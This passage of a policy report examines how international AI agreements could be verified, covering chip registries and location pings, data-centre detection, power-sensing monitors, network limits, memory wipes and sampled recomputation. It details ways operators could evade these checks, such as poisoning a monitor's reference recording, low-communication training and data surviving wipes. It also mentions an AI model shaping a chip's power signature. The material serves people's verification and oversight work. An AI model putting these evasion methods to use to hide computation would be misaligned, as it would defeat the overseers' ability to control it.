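The basic tool is a registry that lists each chip's serial number, owner and declared location. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces export controls. CNAS (2025) suggested that BIS use its existing powers to require companies to give notice whenever they export or re-export a controlled chip or transfer its ownership.

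An international agreement would need much more. In the system that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, inspectors follow every AI chip from the factory through testing and packaging until somebody installs it in a monitored building. Governments normally refuse transfers to anywhere else, and close any factory whose output they can't track. As a last resort, they could halt all production. Koopmanschap and Barten judge this system sufficient for now, since nobody can secretly build a factory capable of making leading AI chips. A registry also works about as well for small clusters as for large ones, because it tracks each chip, although stealing only a few hundred chips is easier. The analysis covers only technical feasibility, and doesn't explain how China and the United States would check each other's registries.

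Today's export controls fall far short of this. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each sale gives smugglers an opportunity. BIS relies on trade records, intelligence, tips, companies' own disclosures and visits to overseas customers. American officials have also secretly put tracking devices in some high-risk shipments, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). Such a device can show where a shipment went, but it can't locate a chip that somebody has since moved to another server.

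Nobody knows how many chips have reached China illegally. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate of more than 450,000 in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents through 2025, with 90% confidence. Its median of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total AI computing power.

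Prosecutors and journalists have already documented the smuggling of nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents, which is close to the lower end of Epoch AI's range. The true total depends on how much smuggling has gone undetected. If half has, the total is about 600,000. If 90% has, it is about 3 million, well above Epoch AI's range.

The smuggling of AI chips is no longer in dispute. Jensen Huang heads Nvidia, which designs most of these chips. He once said there was "no evidence" of smuggling, as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, often points out. But in December 2026 he told senators that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia's chips, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026).

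### How a ping limits a chip's location

Location verification means checking where a chip is after its sale. The most promising method relies on the speed of light. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number and starts a timer. The chip signs the number with its built-in secret key, as in an attestation, and sends the result back. The server stops the timer and checks the signature. The number is new each time, so nobody can prepare the answer in advance.

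The signal has to travel to the chip and back. If the round trip takes time T and the signal's speed is at most v, the distance d between the server and the chip satisfies

$$d \le \frac{vT}{2}$$

Light travels about 200,000 km a second in glass fibre and 300,000 km a second in empty space. A round trip of 10 milliseconds leaves at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 1,000 km if the signal went by fibre and within 1,500 km by any route. A cautious verifier uses the larger figure, because radio signals can travel at almost the speed of light in empty space.

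Real signals take longer because cables don't run straight, equipment along the way adds delay, and the chip needs a moment to sign. These delays make the chip look farther away than it is. An owner can also slow down the reply but can't make it travel faster than light, so a short round trip proves that the chip is near the server. A long round trip proves very little, so a regulator should ask the owner to prove that the chip is in a permitted place, and treat the lack of a proof as a reason to look further.

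Suppose an exporter sells a chip to a data centre in Singapore, where there is a trusted server. If the chip replies to the server within 10 milliseconds, it cannot be on Hainan, an island in the far south of China about 2,000 km away, or on the Chinese mainland. The same reply to a server in Taipei would not rule out the mainland, which is less than 200 km away. Ruling it out would take a round trip of barely more than a millisecond. Several servers can narrow the area further. If the replies show that the chip is within 600 km of one server and within 900 km of another, it must be where circles of those radii around the servers overlap.

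*Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), says this method is much less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and precise enough for export controls. It estimates that a software-only version would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Engineers have since demonstrated the method on Nvidia H100s, according to *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026).

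### How pings compare with other methods

*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), a study by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares tracking methods in five categories. Feldgoise explained the results in his interview with Tavenner.

- In physical inspections, somebody visits the data centre and checks the chips.
- In mail-in inspections, the owner sends chips away for checking.
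- In video inspections, the inspector looks at them through a camera.
- Inventory management tools are software for keeping track of equipment.
- Geolocation mechanisms include GPS, pings, and "topology-based" methods, which estimate a chip's position from the networks it connects to.

The study requires a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings currently meet all four criteria. Every other method is not secure enough, and some are also not accurate or verifiable enough. A video inspection, for example, is hard to trust if the customer is holding the camera.

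Feldgoise and his colleagues compared the cost-effectiveness of the two methods that passed, pings and inspections, by simulating more than 10 million scenarios. For each scenario, they estimated each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would be expected to detect. Inspections didn't find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. Since so little is known about smuggling, it helps that this result doesn't depend on one particular guess. But the more cost-effective method could still miss most smuggled chips. Feldgoise says that pings have "serious limitations", and that it is impossible to know how much smuggling they would deter by making it more difficult. He expects them to help mainly by giving investigators leads and making smuggling more expensive.

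The study recommends that BIS initially accept any method that meets the four criteria, and describes inspections as a useful supplement to pings, especially for following up. Suppose several replies from a data centre look wrong, and an inspector arrives with a registry listing 10,000 serial numbers. If 500 of the chips are missing, asking to see 60 chosen at random from the list gives her a 95% chance of picking at least one that isn't there (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). If only 50 are missing, 60 checks give her a 26% chance, and she would need about 600 to reach 95%.

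### What a location doesn't reveal

A chip with no network connection can't respond to a ping, and many chips are offline for legitimate reasons. Suppose a million exported chips are in use, 30,000 break or go offline in a year, and smugglers take another 5,000. Investigators then have 35,000 unresponsive chips to account for, one in seven of them smuggled. They would do better to look for patterns, such as 500 chips from the same reseller going offline in the same week. Some secure sites never connect to the internet, so inspectors have to check the chips there in person.

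If somebody copied a chip's secret key, another machine could respond in its place. An American scheme would also miss AI chips that Chinese companies make for Chinese customers, which matters little for export controls but a lot for an international agreement.

The largest gap in location tracking is that a chip can stay where it should be while the wrong people use it. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* distinguishes verifying a chip's location from verifying who uses it and for what. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which might be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. A ping would return the same location in both cases.

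The same article says that real-time tracking isn't feasible at scale. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that there are 20.2 million leading AI chips in the world. Checking each one weekly would take about 33 pings a second, which is little work for a computer, so the pings themselves shouldn't be the problem. Investigating the suspicious results would take far more effort.

### Nvidia's own tracking software

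Companies already track chips for their own purposes. Google tracks the location of the AI chips in its data centres for security reasons, two people familiar with its operations told Reuters in 2025. That December, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software that uses signal delays to indicate which country a chip is in (published in The Standard as *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*). The software was part of a tool, now called Fleet Intelligence, that helps customers monitor their chips' performance. Installing it was optional. At the time, Nvidia wouldn't say whether the software could prevent smuggling.

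A year later, Nvidia announced that non-US cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to use Fleet Intelligence to verify their chips' identity and location for BIS audits (IANS, *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*, 2026). Two days after that report, Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that the tool helps to detect and prevent smuggling, but that no company could stop it alone (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

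This shows how a product can become governance technology with little new engineering. BIS can now use a tool built for customers to check what a cloud company has declared. But Nvidia made the announcement shortly before its chief executive had to appear before Congress, and it can drop the requirement at any time. Such cloud companies are also only some of Nvidia's foreign customers.

### The Chip Security Act

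Members of Congress from both parties want to require chip tracking. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a House version within a week, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised text in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main provisions.

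The bill would give the Commerce Department a year after it becomes law to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that companies export or move between foreign owners. The mechanism would have to provide, "to the maximum extent practicable", a reliable way to check whether a chip has been illegally diverted, using techniques that are feasible when the law passes. It could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic on-site audits. Companies would also have to tell Commerce if a chip's location changes or differs from the one named in its export licence, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill.

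This wording leaves the important choice to Commerce, whose options range from pings and inspections to a company's own statement about where its chips are. The CSET study found only pings and inspections good enough. A rule that accepted written statements would rely on the honesty of the companies it was supposed to check. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" audits needn't be random or unannounced, so a dishonest owner would have time to prepare. She also thinks a year is too long, although Commerce could act sooner.

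Industry groups have opposed the bill. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In an earlier letter, the association and others had asked for a full review of technical feasibility and standards before any legislation, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Transformer adds that Nvidia worries more about losing sales, since foreign customers may buy from someone else if they suspect that its chips contain secret American controls.

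Nvidia may have been less doubtful in private. Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the technical requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) summarises the interview. Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account. He has an interest in saying that his bill is practical. But less than three weeks after the interview, Nvidia started requiring some customers to verify their chips' locations, which makes it hard to argue that it can't be done.

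The worry about trust is harder to answer. China's cybersecurity regulator called Nvidia in to ask whether its chips contained backdoors, partly because American politicians were demanding location checks, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025). Nvidia denies that they do. Software experts told Reuters that Nvidia could add location checks without weakening its chips' security, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund notes that a ping reveals a chip's approximate region, not what it is computing. That should satisfy an engineer who can inspect the software, but a foreign government may still fear that a later update will do more, such as switch the chip off remotely.

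The bill is close to becoming law. Congressional leaders put it and two other chip measures into the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Beijing had already denounced this plan in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval on 3 December (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) published the negotiated text on 8 December.

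Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, reported that the bill would require businesses to track their chips and that the House could vote within days. On 9 December, it still had to pass both chambers, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the bill would also make Commerce require licences for using AI chips remotely. Such a requirement would help with the chip in Singapore, whereas a location check alone would not.

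### Finding data centres that nobody has declared

A registry doesn't help inspectors find chips that were never registered. To find a hidden data centre, they have to start from public records, informants and what buildings look like from outside.

Epoch AI has used public information, including permits, company documents and satellite images, to find the buildings that house about 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. That share is low partly because Epoch looked only for the largest sites. It has traced 15.7 million chips, or 78%, to the particular companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.1 million to China, and the rest belong to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these too, leaving something like a million chips unaccounted for, and no hidden cluster would be much bigger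 than that.

Cooling equipment is the best clue from above that a building houses large numbers of AI chips. A building with 10,000 H100s might cover only 2,000 square metres but need an array of cooling towers. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. The clue gradually disappears as a data centre's power falls below 10 megawatts.

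| H100 equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Data centres of at least this size worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual for the size of building | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital or hotel | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 |

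The figures are from Koopmanschap and Barten, and the estimates of how many data centres exist are rough. Electricity records, like satellite images, are less useful for finding small sites. A steady load of 10 megawatts stands out, but millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power as 100 AI chips. Smaller sites also employ fewer people, so they have fewer potential whistleblowers.

The 10-megawatt limit is based on a single analysis, in which a program that classified satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. Four misses are weak evidence of where the limit lies, and an intelligence agency may well do better. But the estimate assumes that nobody is trying to hide a data centre. If somebody is, inspectors can't rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents, according to the paper, though hiding one at the top of that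 range would be difficult.

Whether a small hidden site matters depends on where an agreement sets its compute limit. At the chip speeds used earlier, 1,000 H100s would take about a month to perform 10²⁴ operations, the limit in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A site too small for satellites to spot reliably could therefore break that agreement. Two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set the limit at 10²⁷ operations, which the same 1,000 chips would need about 80 years to reach. Even 100,000 chips would need nearly ten months.

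So a looser limit is much easier to enforce, but it may allow dangerous models. As algorithms improve, governments also have to lower the limit to keep the same protection. New training methods that work over slow connections could let someone evade the limit by splitting a training run across several small sites.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude from this that finding hidden capacity is the first part of enforcement to become intractable as limits fall. Inspectors can track a known chip equally well in small and large clusters, but a small building they don't know about looks like thousands of others.

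Good tracking of new chips would make the search easier by keeping the hidden stock from growing. Inspectors would only have to account for chips that existed when the agreement began, and some of those would fail or become obsolete every year. The paper therefore doesn't recommend concentrating research on detection, where progress may be harder than in tracking chips or monitoring known data centres.

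## Can physical measurements show what a data centre is computing?

Inspectors who have found a data centre still need to know what its chips are doing. A likely rule would permit inference, so that people can go on using AI, but forbid the training of more powerful models. Inspectors could check compliance by reading the company's code and data, but these are what the company most wants to keep secret. They could instead take measurements from outside the chips, such as the current the chips draw or the amount of data that passes between them.

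This might work because training and inference use the hardware differently. In each training step, the chips run the model on a batch of examples, calculate how to change each weight to improve the results (the gradient), and update the weights. A large training run uses many machines, which have to combine their gradients before the next step. In inference, the weights stay fixed. A chip processes a whole prompt at once and then generates the answer one token at a time, and machines that serve different customers don't need to exchange anything.

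### Plan A's inspected data centres

Plan A, the American-Chinese deal in *AI 2040*, relies on telling these activities apart. As Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains, the two countries would first trace existing chips, of which the plan's authors expect to find 98.5%. They would then move the chips to licensed data centres that the other side's auditors can visit. The equipment for monitoring these sites would take a year or two to get ready. (The blog's author recently recommended grants to organisations working on it.)

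Plan A's monitoring has several layers. Network limits restrict how much data can move in and out of each rack, the cabinet that holds a group of chips. Memory wipes periodically erase what a rack has stored. Both are physical checks that work without anyone reading the data. The other layers check the content of the computations. Network taps let another computer recompute a sample of the work, and cryptographic proofs might eventually verify the work while revealing less about it. Power sensing isn't one of Plan A's main layers, but other proposals include it, and it has the most striking test results.

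The layers don't have to make training impossible. If 1.5% of chips stay hidden, slowing training on the other 98.5% by a factor of 66 would leave the inspected chips with no more training capacity than the hidden ones. Slowing it further would bring less and less benefit. How much a cut in compute delays dangerous AI is also uncertain. Larsen's (2026) best guess in *Plan A*, a post suggesting further research, is that if AI were automating its own development, a tenfold cut in research compute would make progress six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8.

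### Watching a chip's power supply

A chip's power use rises and falls with the work it does. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested whether an inspector could use this to catch forbidden training. Kimpson clamped a Rogowski coil, a loop that picks up changes in a magnetic field, around the power supply cable of a single Nvidia H200 chip and took about 200,000 readings a second. The test assumed that the chip's operator controlled all the software but could not touch the coil.

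The obvious way to use such readings is to teach a program to tell training from inference by giving it examples of both. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) did this with 17 models on one H200. The program was 97% accurate on families of models that weren't in its examples. It detected only 48% to 88% of training that was disguised in one way the examples didn't include, but adding a test for individual weight updates raised this to at least 98%.

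Kimpson's "signature check" needs examples only of permitted work and treats everything else as suspicious, so nobody has to guess in advance how a cheat will disguise training. The program cuts the readings into five-second windows and describes each with 25 numbers about its rhythm and frequencies. It then repeatedly divides the data at random and counts how many divisions it takes to separate each window from the rest. Unusual windows take fewer divisions and get higher scores. The threshold is the score that 5% of windows exceed in a separate recording of permitted work, and the alarm starts when three out of five successive windows exceed it.

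The recordings lasted 23.4 hours and included five disguises for training: alternating it with inference, running both at once, varying the timing of the steps, padding them, and lowering the chip's power limit. The check flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained forbidden training. Kimpson measured this on recordings made while developing the method, so a separate day of continuous monitoring is a fairer test. On that day, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, some only five seconds long, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

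The false-alarm figure is limited evidence because the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours and answered prompts for less than half an hour. The monitor raised no alarms while the chip was answering prompts, but that period was so short that the true rate could be as high as six an hour. Even one alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean about 27,000 a day in a data centre with 10,000 chips. An alarm also shows only that the chip did something undeclared. The monitor was in alarm almost continuously when the chip ran ordinary calculations unrelated to AI.

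Programs that learn from examples also have trouble with unfamiliar work. Kimpson took two such programs, published by Gargiulo and Kulp, and ran them on the new recordings. The one that had learned from disguised training labelled every window of prompt reading as training. The other mostly got prompt reading right but missed all the training in the best-hidden run. Kimpson's equipment and settings differed from Gargiulo and Kulp's, so this isn't a fair comparison of the methods, but an inspector would face the same problem at an unfamiliar data centre.

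### How an operator could blind the monitor

The signature check depends on its reference, the recordings of permitted work. One part of these recordings trains the program to recognise permitted work, and the other part sets the alarm threshold. If the inspectors leave out a permitted activity entirely, they soon find out from the false alarms. A monitor whose reference contained no idle time was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle.

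Other mistakes produce no warning. In one test, Kimpson left idle time out of the data used to teach the program but kept it in the data used to set the threshold. The program rated idle time as unusual, which raised the threshold so far that hidden training fell below it too. The monitor missed all 188 episodes of hidden training, and raised no false alarms that might have made an inspector suspicious.

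An operator could cause the same failure deliberately by training during the recording. The threshold is set so that 5% of the recorded windows exceed it, so once training makes up 5% of the recording, the threshold falls among the training scores. Kimpson added 18 windows of training, or 90 seconds, to 28 minutes of permitted work. The monitor then caught none of the best-hidden training, which it had previously caught every time. It still flagged more than 99% of ordinary, undisguised training, so an inspector who tested it with a run of that kind would be falsely reassured.

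Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors supervise the recordings closely enough to rule out training, and test the monitor with training that closely resembles permitted work. They should also record on several days, because a monitor using a reference from one session flagged 29% of ordinary answer-writing from other days.

A working data centre would be much harder to monitor than Kimpson's test chip. The model in the experiment had 168 million weights, while DeepSeek-R1, an older Chinese model, has 671 billion. A commercial operator also runs many models under changing demand, and the reference would have to cover all these conditions. Kimpson didn't test one coil on several chips, or an operator who keeps adjusting the disguise until the alarm stops.

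Such an operator might have a lot of control over the readings. In one informal demonstration in 2026, an AI model trained a small network so that the chip's power use traced the silhouette of a reclining man. The demonstration didn't involve Kimpson's detector, which uses much finer detail and might have detected the manipulation. Kimpson and colleagues have also detected hidden training in simulated power readings for a whole data centre. This is encouraging, though a real operator may hide training in ways the simulation didn't include.

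### Limiting the traffic between machines

Network limits exploit the need to combine gradients. Suppose a model has a trillion weights and its gradient takes up one byte for each. A rack with a fast internal connection might send 4 terabytes a second, while an inspector might allow it only 10 megabytes. The time needed to send one gradient is then

$$\frac{10^{12}}{4\times10^{12}} = 0.25\ \text{seconds} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{10^{12}}{10^{7}} = 100{,}000\ \text{seconds} \approx 28\ \text{hours}$$

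If the calculations in each training step take ten seconds, the limit makes ordinary training about 10,000 times slower, but it should hardly affect a chatbot. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate that 72 chips running DeepSeek-R1 could handle about 720,000 tokens a second, which is only 1.4 megabytes a second at two bytes per token.

Data centres usually have a very fast network that connects the racks for jobs like training, and a slower one that carries prompts and answers. Plan A would physically remove the faster one. Inspectors would also have to cap the speed of the slower one, because it might still carry a terabyte a second, which is enough to send the gradient in one second.

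Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested their proposed limit of 1 megabyte a second on traffic between two connected machines, each with two Nvidia A100 chips. Training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between the machines, while answering text prompts sent about 10 kilobytes a second. Image generation came close to the limit, with peaks of about 700 kilobytes a second at one request every two seconds. Video generation produced less traffic than image generation because each clip took longer to compute. Text, image and video generation all stayed under the limit, but a busy image service might need a higher one.

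The limit gets weaker if developers find ways to train with less communication. In some methods, each machine trains its own copy of the model and only occasionally exchanges a combined update with the others. It can compress that update too. When Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested one such method, DiLoCo, with 500 steps between exchanges, total traffic fell from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The training still easily triggered their alert, because each exchange caused a burst of 150 to 200 megabytes a second.

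Better methods could be a serious problem. One rough estimate for a trillion-weight model assumes that each rack computes for five minutes, then spends about 50 minutes sending a compressed update at 10 megabytes a second. Training would be only about ten times slower, whereas it would take a 66-fold slowdown to reduce the data centre to the computing power of the hidden chips. But this estimate extrapolates from a much smaller model trained as 20 copies, and a leading data centre might need thousands. There is little public evidence on how well these methods work at that scale, and inspectors would have to keep track of new evidence.

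Reinforcement learning is another gap. A model attempts many tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed, so most of the computation is inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether a network limit would prevent this kind of training. An operator might also produce the attempts on inspected chips and do the training on hidden ones.

The mechanism in its current form is also trivial to fake, as Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge. Their software runs on the operator's own machines, which report their own traffic. A suspicious government would want separate equipment on the cables and have to make sure there were no other connections.

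### Wiping the memory

Memory wipes make it harder to train with little communication. A machine that trains by itself builds up changes to its copy of the model. If a wipe erases these changes and inspectors let the operator reload only an approved model, the operator has to send the changes back in over the restricted network before training can continue. If the changes took 28 hours to send and inspectors wiped the machine every 12, each wipe would come before the machine had received them all. Compression would help the operator here too, although changes from a long training run may not compress well. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper, treats wiping as a supporting defence, along with cutting machines off from outside networks and physically monitoring them.

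An operator could pretend to wipe a machine and keep a copy of the data, so the verifier needs proof that the data is gone. The machine has to fill its whole memory with numbers calculated from a starting value the verifier supplies. The verifier then asks for the numbers at random locations. A machine that can produce them all has no room left for anything else.

An operator might cheat by storing only some of the numbers and recalculating the others when asked. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes how to prevent this with a deadline. Amodo, an engineering company that also hosted the chip in Kimpson's experiment, allowed a millisecond for each answer. The machine's main processor could do 40,900 of the required calculations in that time, so Amodo arranged the numbers to make recreating a missing one take at least 65,536. The machine also has to fill all its memory at once, because otherwise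 the operator could move secret data from one part to another during the wipe.

From its tests on H200s, Amodo estimates that wiping the working memory of one tray (a shelf of a rack) of newer Nvidia GB200 chips would take 43 minutes. Disks are much slower. A one-terabyte drive with an advertised speed of 4,000 megabytes a second slowed sharply after about 12 gigabytes and took an hour and 35 minutes to fill. Amodo got the widely repeated figure of about 24 hours by scaling up the result from this single drive to a GB200 system with 15 terabytes of storage.

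It is unclear how much data could survive a full wipe. One reader of Amodo's results calculated that about 110 terabytes would remain across a rack, enough for 110 copies of a trillion-byte model. Most of this is spare space inside the drives, which a computer can't normally reach but an operator might use by rewriting the drives' internal software. Amodo expects that a minimal operating system would bring the unwipeable total below one gigabyte. The two figures probably measure different things, and the larger one matters more when guarding against a determined government.

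Amodo plans to study filling several disks at once and wiping only part of a system each time. One Plan A author favours keeping the disks outside the racks, so that only the working memory needs wiping, and reloading from a store of approved models over a fast connection. The same author suggests that the verifier's servers could send random data to the racks over the very fast network that Plan A takes away from the operator. At 4 terabytes a second, sending the 500 terabytes needed to fill a rack would take about two minutes, compared with nearly three hours over an ordinary data-centre link, though writing the data to the disks would still be slow.

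### What inspectors learn and what operators lose

A coil on a power cable shows when a chip is busy and roughly what kind of work it is doing, but not the prompts, answers or weights. It doesn't slow the chip down. The burden on the operator is having to tell inspectors about every kind of work in advance and let them record it. A company that launched a confidential new product or ran an experiment would set off the alarm unless it had told them first.

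Network limits reveal even less, since inspectors need to know only how much data moves and when, so the operator can encrypt all of it. The volume of traffic might still reveal something about the models. Sarbakysh and Moskvin think engineers could install simple monitors and limiters in a couple of person-weeks. But a limit that delays gradients also delays an honest operator loading a model. At their proposed limit of 1 megabyte a second, a trillion-byte model would take more than 11 days to load. Inspectors could let approved models through faster, perhaps by having a trusted server check the weights first, but the operator would then have to trust that server with the weights.

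Inspectors learn almost nothing about the operator's business from a memory wipe, because they see only numbers they could have calculated themselves. But the operator loses 3% of a machine's time to a 43-minute daily wipe, or 14% to a 24-hour weekly wipe, plus the time it takes to reload the model.

Some agreements would also restrict which models a company may run. A network limit would not help enforce this, because the company could answer customers with a banned model instead of an approved one and the traffic would look much the same.

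## Can computations be checked without revealing secrets?

To catch a company serving customers a banned model, an inspector has to find out which model produced a given answer. The simplest way would be to run the prompt through the model and see whether the same answer comes out, but that would expose the company's weights and its customers' prompts to someone who may work for a rival government.

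Engineers are working on three ways around this. Recomputation means rerunning a small random sample of the work under conditions both sides accept. A zero-knowledge proof shows cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Confidential computing processes data inside a hardware-protected area that the machine's operator can't read, and the chip itself reports what it ran.

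### Recording now and checking later

Recomputation starts with a record that the company can't rewrite. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting network taps on every wire that carries information into or out of a cluster. Each tap calculates fingerprints of the passing traffic, like the fingerprint in a commitment. The verifier receives only the fingerprints, and the company stores the traffic.

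Later, the verifier picks some fingerprints at random and asks the company for the traffic behind them. A separate computer checks that the traffic matches the fingerprints, runs the declared model on the recorded prompts, and compares its answers with the recorded ones. The company doesn't know in advance which fingerprints the verifier will pick, and it can't alter the traffic afterwards without changing the fingerprints.

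The draft design *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes this principle as "capture everything, challenge and audit random samples after". Auditing later lets inspectors check old records with newer software, so anyone trying to cheat would have to guess what future software will miss.

The taps monitor only the cluster's outside connections. Cankaya and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to extract the results of a secret computation, though it doesn't directly prevent the computation. A secretly trained model couldn't be moved out of the cluster or used to answer outside queries without risking a mismatch. But it would still be there if the agreement collapsed, which is one reason to combine taps with memory wipes.

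### How small a sample is enough

Suppose the verifier reruns a randomly chosen fraction f of all outputs, and the company sends out k false ones. Each false output escapes with probability 1 − f, so the chance of catching at least one is

$$1-(1-f)^k$$

If the verifier reruns one output in a thousand, it has a 63% chance of catching a company that sends 1,000 false outputs, and a 99.3% chance of catching one that sends 5,000. These chances are the same whether the company also sends a million honest outputs or a billion.

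A smuggler would find this standard hard to meet. If each false output carries 2 kilobytes of hidden data, 5,000 of them carry 10 megabytes, which is a hundred-thousandth of a trillion-byte model. In the two-firm race described earlier, a 26% chance of detection was enough to make honesty the better choice, and about 300 false outputs would give the verifier that chance. The draft design relies on the same reasoning by assuming a "covert adversary", a term from cryptography for someone who cheats only if they expect to stay hidden. Unlike an attacker who doesn't mind being seen, a covert adversary can't keep trying until something works, because every attempt has to go undetected.

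The formula assumes that the taps record everything and that the company can't influence the sample. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) adds that sampling gives a security guarantee only if the protocol specifies what attackers can do and prevents them from changing intermediate results.

The verifier also has to distinguish cheating from innocent hardware errors. If it reruns a million outputs a day and the hardware makes one such error per million, it will get about one false alarm a day. A government that treats every alarm as a violation will soon wreck the agreement, but if it dismisses them all, cheats can pass off violations as errors. The draft design therefore calls for testing to learn what innocent errors look like, and for both sides to agree in advance how to investigate any other mismatches.

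### Getting the same answer twice

Identical chips running the same model on the same prompt can give slightly different results, because they round numbers as they go. For example, a computer that keeps only three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right gets 100, because it rounds 100.4 down twice. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

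The order in which an AI chip adds numbers can depend on how many other prompts it is processing, and this can cause tiny rounding differences. When two possible next tokens are almost tied, such a difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer may then change too. Some models also send each token to a few specialised parts of the network, and a small rounding difference can change which parts process it.

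These differences are much smaller than those caused by changing the model. In *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) compared the raw scores that a small Llama model gives to every possible next token. Rounding changed these scores by a total of about 4 over three tokens. Compressing the model to save memory changed them by at least 3,499, and a single extra step of training by at least 471. An inspector who can see the raw scores could therefore set a threshold of 15 or 20 and detect very slight changes to the model.

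Taps usually record only the chosen tokens, not the scores. DiFR checks those tokens despite the rounding. When a model writes an answer, its software picks each token by a random-looking draw that favors better-scoring tokens. The software calculates the draw from a starting number called a seed, so a verifier who knows the seed can repeat it on a trusted copy of the model. DiFR measures how far each recorded token is from the copy's choice and adds up the distances. A near-tie between tokens adds little to the total, but a substitute model keeps adding to it over a long answer.

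Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues use the same idea to prevent the theft of model weights. A thief who has broken into a company's servers could disguise the weights as ordinary answers, since the servers send out roughly a terabyte of answers a day. But once the seed is known, usually only one token is plausible at each point, and never more than three, so there is little room to hide data. This holds even when the request is for random numbers. In one informal test, a Llama model that had already seen 99 random numbers gave only two different continuations in ten attempts. Because the tool helps protect their weights, AI developers have their own reasons to build it.

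Another solution is to make the software give exactly the same result each time. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service that fixes the software version, the type of chip and the chip's clock speed for each request. It also adds numbers in the same order however many prompts the chip is handling. DeepSeek and Thinking Machines already use deterministic software to train models. DeepSeek reports very little loss of speed, and Thinking Machines reports a loss of about 5%. Whole-number arithmetic avoids the problem because whole numbers add up to the same total in any order.

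### Whose computer does the rerun?

If the rerun happens on the verifier's hardware, the verifier knows which program ran. It can compare the program and the weights with a list of approved ones, which is easier than working out whether unfamiliar code is secretly training a model. But the verifier's machine then holds the company's weights and its customers' prompts, and might leak them.

Limiting how fast data can leak protects long secrets much better than short ones. Suppose physical barriers limit any leak to a thousand bits a second. Leaking a trillion-byte model would take about 250 years, so the weights would be fairly safe, but leaking a 10-kilobyte description of a new training method would take 80 seconds.

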